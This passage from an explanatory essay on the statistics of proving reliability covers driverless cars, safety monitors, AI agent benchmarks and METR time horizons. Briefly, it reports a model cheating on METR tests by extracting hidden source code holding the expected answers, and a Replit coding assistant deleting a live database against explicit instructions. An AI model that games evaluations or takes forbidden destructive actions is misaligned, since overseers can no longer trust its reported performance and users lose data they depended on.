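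By the same method, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the least favourable prior, a good car has the lowest death rate the study allows, one in 10¹⁵ miles, so even one death is strong evidence that the car isn't a good one. The method can become too cautious. For a limit 20% below the human rate and a record with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with RAND's 5 billion. Even a car whose recorded death rate was one-fifteenth of the limit would just miss this requirement. By then an assessor would have enough data to use ordinary statistics, or could state a less extreme belief about how safe a good car might be.

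Injuries are more common than deaths, so their rates can be compared after far fewer miles. The same test needs only 2.75 million miles for a type of crash that happens 100 times as often as a death. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, at first mostly with safety drivers. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January of that year. They found about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than for human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence of fewer injuries on the streets where Waymo operated, though the company did the analysis itself and had to estimate the human rates.

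A record of 56.7 million miles is much weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance and would have a 54% chance of causing none. The national rate also includes rural highways, so a fair comparison needs a rate for the same kinds of street. An assessor also cannot assume that deaths fall by the same percentage as injuries, because a car might avoid many low-speed collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

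### What the records have to contain

Operators must also record failures in enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. The paper studies what happens when the record shows that the monitor failed but not in which of these ways.

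The missing detail makes no difference if there are no failures, but it can matter a great deal after even one. In one example, the assessor is 90% confident at the start that the monitor fails on no more than about one decision in nine billion, and after a failure wants to return to 95% confidence in the bound supported before it. When the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before failing, an assessor who took the type of failure into account needed about 10 trillion more, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who ignored it. If the assessor also couldn't rule out that a good monitor makes only one of the two errors, no number of further correct decisions was enough.

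This is because a sceptic can use the type of failure as evidence. Suppose the monitor intervened needlessly. The sceptic may argue that a good monitor hardly ever does this, and that its few failures are missed dangers, so this monitor isn't a good one. If the record gives only the total number of failures, the sceptic can't argue this, because the failure could just as well have been a missed danger, which a good monitor sometimes has.

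Treating all failures alike can therefore lead to too much confidence, even though it looks cautious. Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and using the lowest result. Their largest effects come from extreme cases, and their targets are illustrative. Developers who know that their detector regularly makes both errors could rule out the worst case.

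The study covers only missing labels, but wrong labels may be a bigger problem in practice. For example, if the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the recording can't show whether there would have been one without the braking. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened, and the simulation may be wrong.

### After an update

A record supports a prediction only while the vehicle and its conditions stay much the same. Retraining changes the network's weights, a new camera changes the images the network processes, and moving to a new city changes the roads, signs and weather. Inputs can also shift without any decision by the operator, for example when winter comes or more cyclists start using a road. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter performance, and note that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a fleet will run.

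The safest response to a change is to restart the mileage count. For a bound on the death rate, that would mean driving another 275 million miles after every significant update, which no developer could do while also improving its software every few months.

Developers can avoid this by showing that the change doesn't affect safety. A new design for the passenger's screen needs no new test miles if the screen can't influence the driving. Proving this for a retrained detector is much harder, because any of its outputs may have changed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, consider another argument, that a separate safety system keeps the car's overall failure rate about constant while the learned parts change. They treat this only as a first approximation, because retraining also changes which mistakes the safety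 system has to catch.

**Linking the old record to the new version.** Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead include the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support a human-level claim given the 90% initial belief. The new version then needs the following distance to support the same claim:

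| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The same figures apply if the car is unchanged but moves to a new city. In the worst case, the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the target, so the old record gives no information about the new version. Past a certain point, a longer old record increases the number of new miles required, because it makes the worst case look more likely.

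At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had a 90% belief that the old version was 100 times safer than human drivers, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor who could justify the 90% belief for the new version directly would do better to use that. One who couldn't would still need about 100 million fewer miles than RAND's 275 million.

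The method is promising for small, well-understood changes. For retraining, the hard part is justifying 99% instead of 80%. The developer could run both versions on the same recorded drives and look for obstacles that only the new one misses. This would reveal common problems, but a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

**Separate records for separate conditions.** If only the inputs have shifted, part of the old record may still be usable. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a model with a separate failure probability for each driving situation, and the assessor updates these probabilities as evidence accumulates. If more of the example detector's obstacles start to appear at dusk, the operator can recalculate the detector's overall miss rate from its separate daylight and dusk rates without new tests. But each estimate needs enough data of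 its own, and the calculation doesn't help with situations new to the vehicle.

### Monitoring and repair

Accidents happen too seldom to give timely warning, so engineers also count less serious events. A safety performance indicator is a measurement that shows whether a claim in the assurance case still holds. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the main claim is that a car won't hit pedestrians, and a supporting claim is that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably flawed. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

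A poorly chosen indicator can mislead. Developers of driverless cars have often reported disengagements, occasions when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues explain why fewer disengagements don't necessarily mean a safer car. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention, and fail to take over when they should. Publishing the number also gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements instead of accidents. The trend in disengagements is still useful for planning tests.

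Aviation has the most developed system for learning from failures. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents as well as accidents, and investigators look for the causes. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires operators to correct a fault or work around it. In extreme cases it can ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX. Certification rules don't allow any single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so a fault will often cause a minor incident before it contributes to an accident.

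Peter Bishop built a statistical model of this process. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it shows that, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs fail and the fleet keeps operating after someone discovers a fault. The total number of accidents over the fleet's life has a limit that depends on how many faults there are and how often monitoring reveals one before it causes an accident.

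Suppose an aircraft has ten faults, and each incident gives engineers a 50% chance of removing the fault behind it. Each fault then causes two incidents on average, or 20 in all. If one incident in 20 is an accident, the fleet can expect one accident from these faults, however long it flies.

This argument depends on repairs removing faults without adding many new ones. Bishop and colleagues say nobody can take this for granted with machine learning or with very complex conventional software. Retraining might make the failure probability fluctuate without lasting improvement. If each retraining of the example detector fixes one kind of miss and introduces another, the faults never run out and the number of accidents has no limit. A developer can repair a conventional guard in the usual way, so improving the guard as well as the detector may be a safer response to an incident.

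### When one failure is too many

Learning from failures is acceptable only if society can tolerate the failures. A slow vehicle that bumps into a pallet does little harm, and its developers can use the incident to prevent others. Bloomfield and Rushby say that this approach doesn't directly apply to systems too important to fail, such as those whose failure would be irreversible or threaten human existence.

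Staged deployment doesn't solve the problem for such systems. Starting with a few copies doesn't help if one copy could do all the damage. And when future use will greatly exceed past use, the guaranteed chance of avoiding a failure is hardly higher than the initial confidence that the system is fault-free. If people can accept only a one in 10,000 chance that the system ever fails, the assessor has to be about 99.99% sure that it is fault-free before it operates.

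Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the same monitoring methods on these systems to detect near misses, so that operators can impose controls before development or deployment reaches a critical stage. This can work if serious failures usually follow smaller ones that the monitors can recognise. Operators may be unable to check that in advance, and a long period without near misses could mean either that the system is safe or that its failures give no warning.

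## Judging reliability that improves by percentages

If a system's first failure would be irreversible, an assessor has to be almost certain, before the system runs, that it will never fail. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, doubt that anyone can be that certain. They argue that attackers, rare situations and unknown dangers make zero risk impossible in any real system, and that developers should instead keep reducing the chance of failure.

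### The case for adding nines

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure progress in "nines of reliability". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

A 90% success rate is one nine, and 99.99% is four nines. The obstacle detector has two nines, and the target for the whole vehicle is four.

For ordinary harms, each extra nine of reliability is worth less than the one before. Over 10,000 obstacles, going from 99% to 99.9% prevents 90 collisions, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents only 9 more. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that many systems become reliable enough, but argue that this doesn't apply to a catastrophe that would permanently end humanity's prospects. If the chance of one is 1% a year, civilisation will last about 100 years on average, compared with about 1,000 years at 0.1% and 10,000 at 0.01%, so the later nines are still very valuable.

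Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that progress is slow because "every single nine is the same amount of work". His team added two or three nines of reliability in about five years. He had a faultless ride in a Waymo demonstration car in about 2014. He thinks the gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where failures do the most harm.

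These arguments make a strong case for judging reliability by steady improvement. No system is perfect, each tenfold cut in the failure rate removes 90% of the remaining failures, and work on models and data has kept producing such cuts. At Tesla's pace, the detector would gain the two nines it lacks in three to five years. It might take less time now. Patel suggests that large models already have some of the common sense that self-driving teams had to build, though Karpathy was less sure how much of it they have.

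### Improving a system and checking the improvement

Small gains in the reliability of each step make a large difference to long tasks. If an agent must get 100 steps right in a row, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰.

| Failures per step | Nines | Chance of completing 100 steps | Failure-free tests of a step for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
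| 1 in 100 | 2 | 37% | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 90% | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 99% | 46,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 99.99999% | 4.6 billion |

An agent that fails on one step in 100 is nearly useless for such a task, while one that fails on one step in 10,000 is very good at it. Anyone who uses both will reasonably feel that reliability has improved enormously.

Going from a 1% failure rate to one in a billion takes about 23 halvings. If each new model halved the rate and a developer released one a year, that would take 23 years. It would take 12 to 18 years at Tesla's pace.

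Karpathy's rule covers only the work of achieving each nine of reliability. Confirming a nine takes ten times as many tests as confirming the previous one, so testing eventually takes far more work than improving the system. A team that can run only 46,000 test demands on each new version can never use those tests to claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, however good its system becomes.

Improvement also becomes harder to see as the miss rate falls. Suppose a developer tests an old and a new detector on the same 10,000 obstacles. If the old one misses 1% and the new one 0.5%, they will miss about 100 and 50 obstacles, and the gain is obvious. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the developer should expect about one miss from the old detector and one or none from the new, which is too few to show a gain. It would take a million obstacles to produce about 100 and 50 misses again. A developer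 who judges progress by the percentage will therefore stop being able to detect it at about the miss rate the example vehicle needs.

### Reliability of AI agents

Recent measurements of AI agents show that reliability doesn't automatically rise with accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, which included actions such as issuing refunds, five times each. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made some tools fail.

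Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the others. Recent models' reported confidence was noticeably closer to their real success rates, and they broke noticeably fewer rules. But models that could solve a task often solved it on some attempts and not others, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

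Consistency here means how closely the outcomes of repeated runs agree, not how often the runs succeed. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a detector that missed the same pallet in every run would count as perfectly consistent.

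*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures the share of tasks that an agent completes on every run. Suppose one agent always completes the same 90% of its tasks and never completes the rest, while another has a 90% chance of completing any task. Both average 90%, but over five runs, the first completes 90% of the tasks on all five and the second only 59%. An operator could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but not the second.

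These benchmarks are far too small to support a strict bound. Even if an agent completed all 26 customer-service tasks, and those tasks were a fair sample of its work, we could say with 99% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 16% of tasks. Running each task five times adds little, because the repeats are not new tasks. Marking can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the original 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key.

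*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum score for each measure before the runs begin, and reporting the measures separately so that a good score on one cannot compensate for a bad score on another. This is closer to certification than reporting a single average. But a minimum of 99.9% for following rules means little unless there are enough runs to tell 99.9% from 99%.

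### What time horizons imply about high reliability

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes. The model itself is usually much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its 80% horizon was only about three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

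METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, but a simple assumption gives an idea of how short it might be. Suppose the model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours,

chance of completing a task of L hours = 2^(−L/16).

The horizon falls to about 14 minutes at 99% reliability and about eight seconds at 99.99%. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula doesn't fit the data well. It puts the 80% horizon at about five hours, but the measured value is three. Applied to the three-hour figure, the same formula gives a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. A logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, drawn through both measurements, gives about four minutes.

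The assumption is also doubtful because failures depend heavily on the task. METR looked at tasks close to the horizon of an earlier model, GPT-5. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant chance of failure per minute wouldn't produce that pattern. A model may never complete some short tasks, so an operator can't make every task safe by keeping it under 14 minutes.

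METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. Only five of those 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be more sensitive to broken ones. If one task in 100 is impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect model will score 99%.

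METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating attempts, and METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

The 50% horizon has doubled about every four months, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If they do, the 99% horizon would grow from 14 minutes to 16 hours in about two years. A model like that could do a great deal of useful work, but it would still fail on one in 100 tasks of that length.

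METR released new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Reliability is also easiest to measure on those tasks, so a trend based on them may be too optimistic about other work.

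### What a rising average can hide

Machine learning has focused on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case, according to Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist quoted in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025). His colleague George Pappas contrasts researchers, who may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, with safety engineers, who want error rates of 10⁻⁹.

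A system that fails less often can do more harm. Suppose agent A fails on 2% of its tasks, and each failure costs $10 to fix. Agent B fails on only 1%, but one in 100 of its failures deletes a customer's database, which costs $1 million. Over 10,000 tasks, A's failures cost about $2,000 and B's about $1 million. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

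They leave safety out of their overall score for this reason and treat it as a separate constraint. But their safety score is also an average. They multiply the frequency of rule violations by their average severity, counting a minor violation as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent with minor violations on 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score as one with serious violations on 1%. The second agent is much worse for a company that can recover from any number of small mistakes but not from losing its customers' data.

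The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that ordinary training can fail to control rare, harmful events, and that searching for dangerous inputs can't cover a very large input space. Developers who correct every failure they find may improve the average a lot and still leave the worst failures in place.

The average also shifts with the operational profile, as the detector's did at dusk. The National Academies give the example of medical imaging systems trained on data from a university hospital and then used on quite different patients, such as military veterans.

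**Trends that flatten.** Extending a trend beyond the tested range is as risky for detectors as it was for the reliability growth models. Suppose 0.1% of obstacles are invisible to the camera at any distance, and each new detector halves the other misses. The miss rate falls from 1% to 0.55%, 0.33% and then 0.21%. It can never fall below 0.1% without a different sensor, even though those four results could suggest steady progress towards 0.01%.

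Something similar may have happened with deliberate attacks on image classifiers. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had made progress on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such attacks, but had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70%. A later method may do better, but the earlier gains did not guarantee that it would.

An upgrade can also introduce new failures while removing old ones. Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 obstacles and the new one misses 50, but ten of those 50 are people in reflective jackets, whom the old one never missed. The new detector misses fewer obstacles overall but is worse at detecting the people most likely to be walking around the site. If the engineers designed the guard around the old detector's weaknesses, such as low pallets, the guard may not stop for these people either.

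More use can also cancel out the improvement. An agent that fails on 1% of 1,000 tasks a day fails ten times a day, while a successor that fails on 0.1% of 100,000 tasks a day fails 100 times. Patel makes a related point about coding, which is that a human driver makes a mistake about once in seven years, but an AI system writes code so fast that it would do seven years' worth of work in much less time.

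### When a measured improvement may be enough

These objections are weaker where people can undo the harm. Programmers use AI coding assistants widely even though the assistants make many mistakes, because someone reviews the code before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

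Where a machine replaces a person, the person's failure rate is a natural standard, as in the crash comparisons for driverless cars. Suppose human drivers on the example site hit five obstacles in every 10,000 they encounter, the vehicle would hit three, and the collisions are equally mild. With 100,000 encounters a year, switching to the vehicle would prevent 20 collisions a year. An operator who waits two years for evidence that the vehicle meets its target of one in 10,000 accepts 40 extra collisions. A strict approval process can therefore cause harm by delaying a system that is already safer than what it replaces.

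That is a good argument for lowering the target in such cases, but the operator still needs evidence. If the vehicle hits 20 of 67,000 obstacles, the operator can say with 99% confidence that its rate is below the human rate of five in 10,000. This is itself a failure bound, though a loose one. It takes more obstacles to establish than the 46,000 without a collision that would show a rate of one in 10,000, because a vehicle only slightly better than human drivers will have collisions during the test, and the operator needs enough of them to tell the two rates apart.

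Supporters of gradual improvement can also point out that a strict bound may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), about the safety of particle colliders, splits the probability of a disaster into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety case claims a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, but there is one chance in 1,000 that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the system fails on 1% of demands. The possible mistake alone then contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, 10,000 times the claimed figure. The same work notes that the safety argument for an earlier collider had a significant flaw that experts missed at the time. This is a reason to distrust very small failure probabilities from any source, including an extrapolated trend, where the chance of a mistake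 is probably higher.

### When the two views conflict

The gradual view is mainly about expected performance, while a failure bound is the highest failure rate that the evidence does not rule out. Knowing the expected performance is enough to choose between two detectors, but not to let a vehicle drive among people. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that developers in high-stakes industries often have to provide positive evidence that the risk is below an acceptable threshold.

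The views conflict when a developer offers a trend of improvement as evidence of reliability. A company might argue that because its detector has halved its misses with every release, the next release will be safe without a guard. The past releases give reason to expect fewer misses, but they don't show that the miss rate will be below one in 10,000. The views also conflict if a regulator refuses a system because it falls short of a stricter target, even though its failure rate is well measured and below the human one.

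The conflict is sharper for irreversible failures. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a good reason to add another nine, but their calculation doesn't measure how many nines a system already has. If the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 10% a year, one more nine only reduces it to 1%. People can often tell that a safeguard reduces risk without knowing the size of the risk, just as a second lock makes a door safer even if nobody knows how often burglars try it. That is enough to justify adding the safeguard but not running the system, because the remaining risk could still be far too high.

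Gradual improvement can also make a bound easier to justify. If a better detector misses 0.1% of obstacles instead of 1%, the same bound requires only 90% confidence that the vehicle's guard is fault-free, instead of 99%. A test of a few thousand obstacles could support the 0.1% figure, and 90% confidence in a simple guard is much easier to defend than 99%.
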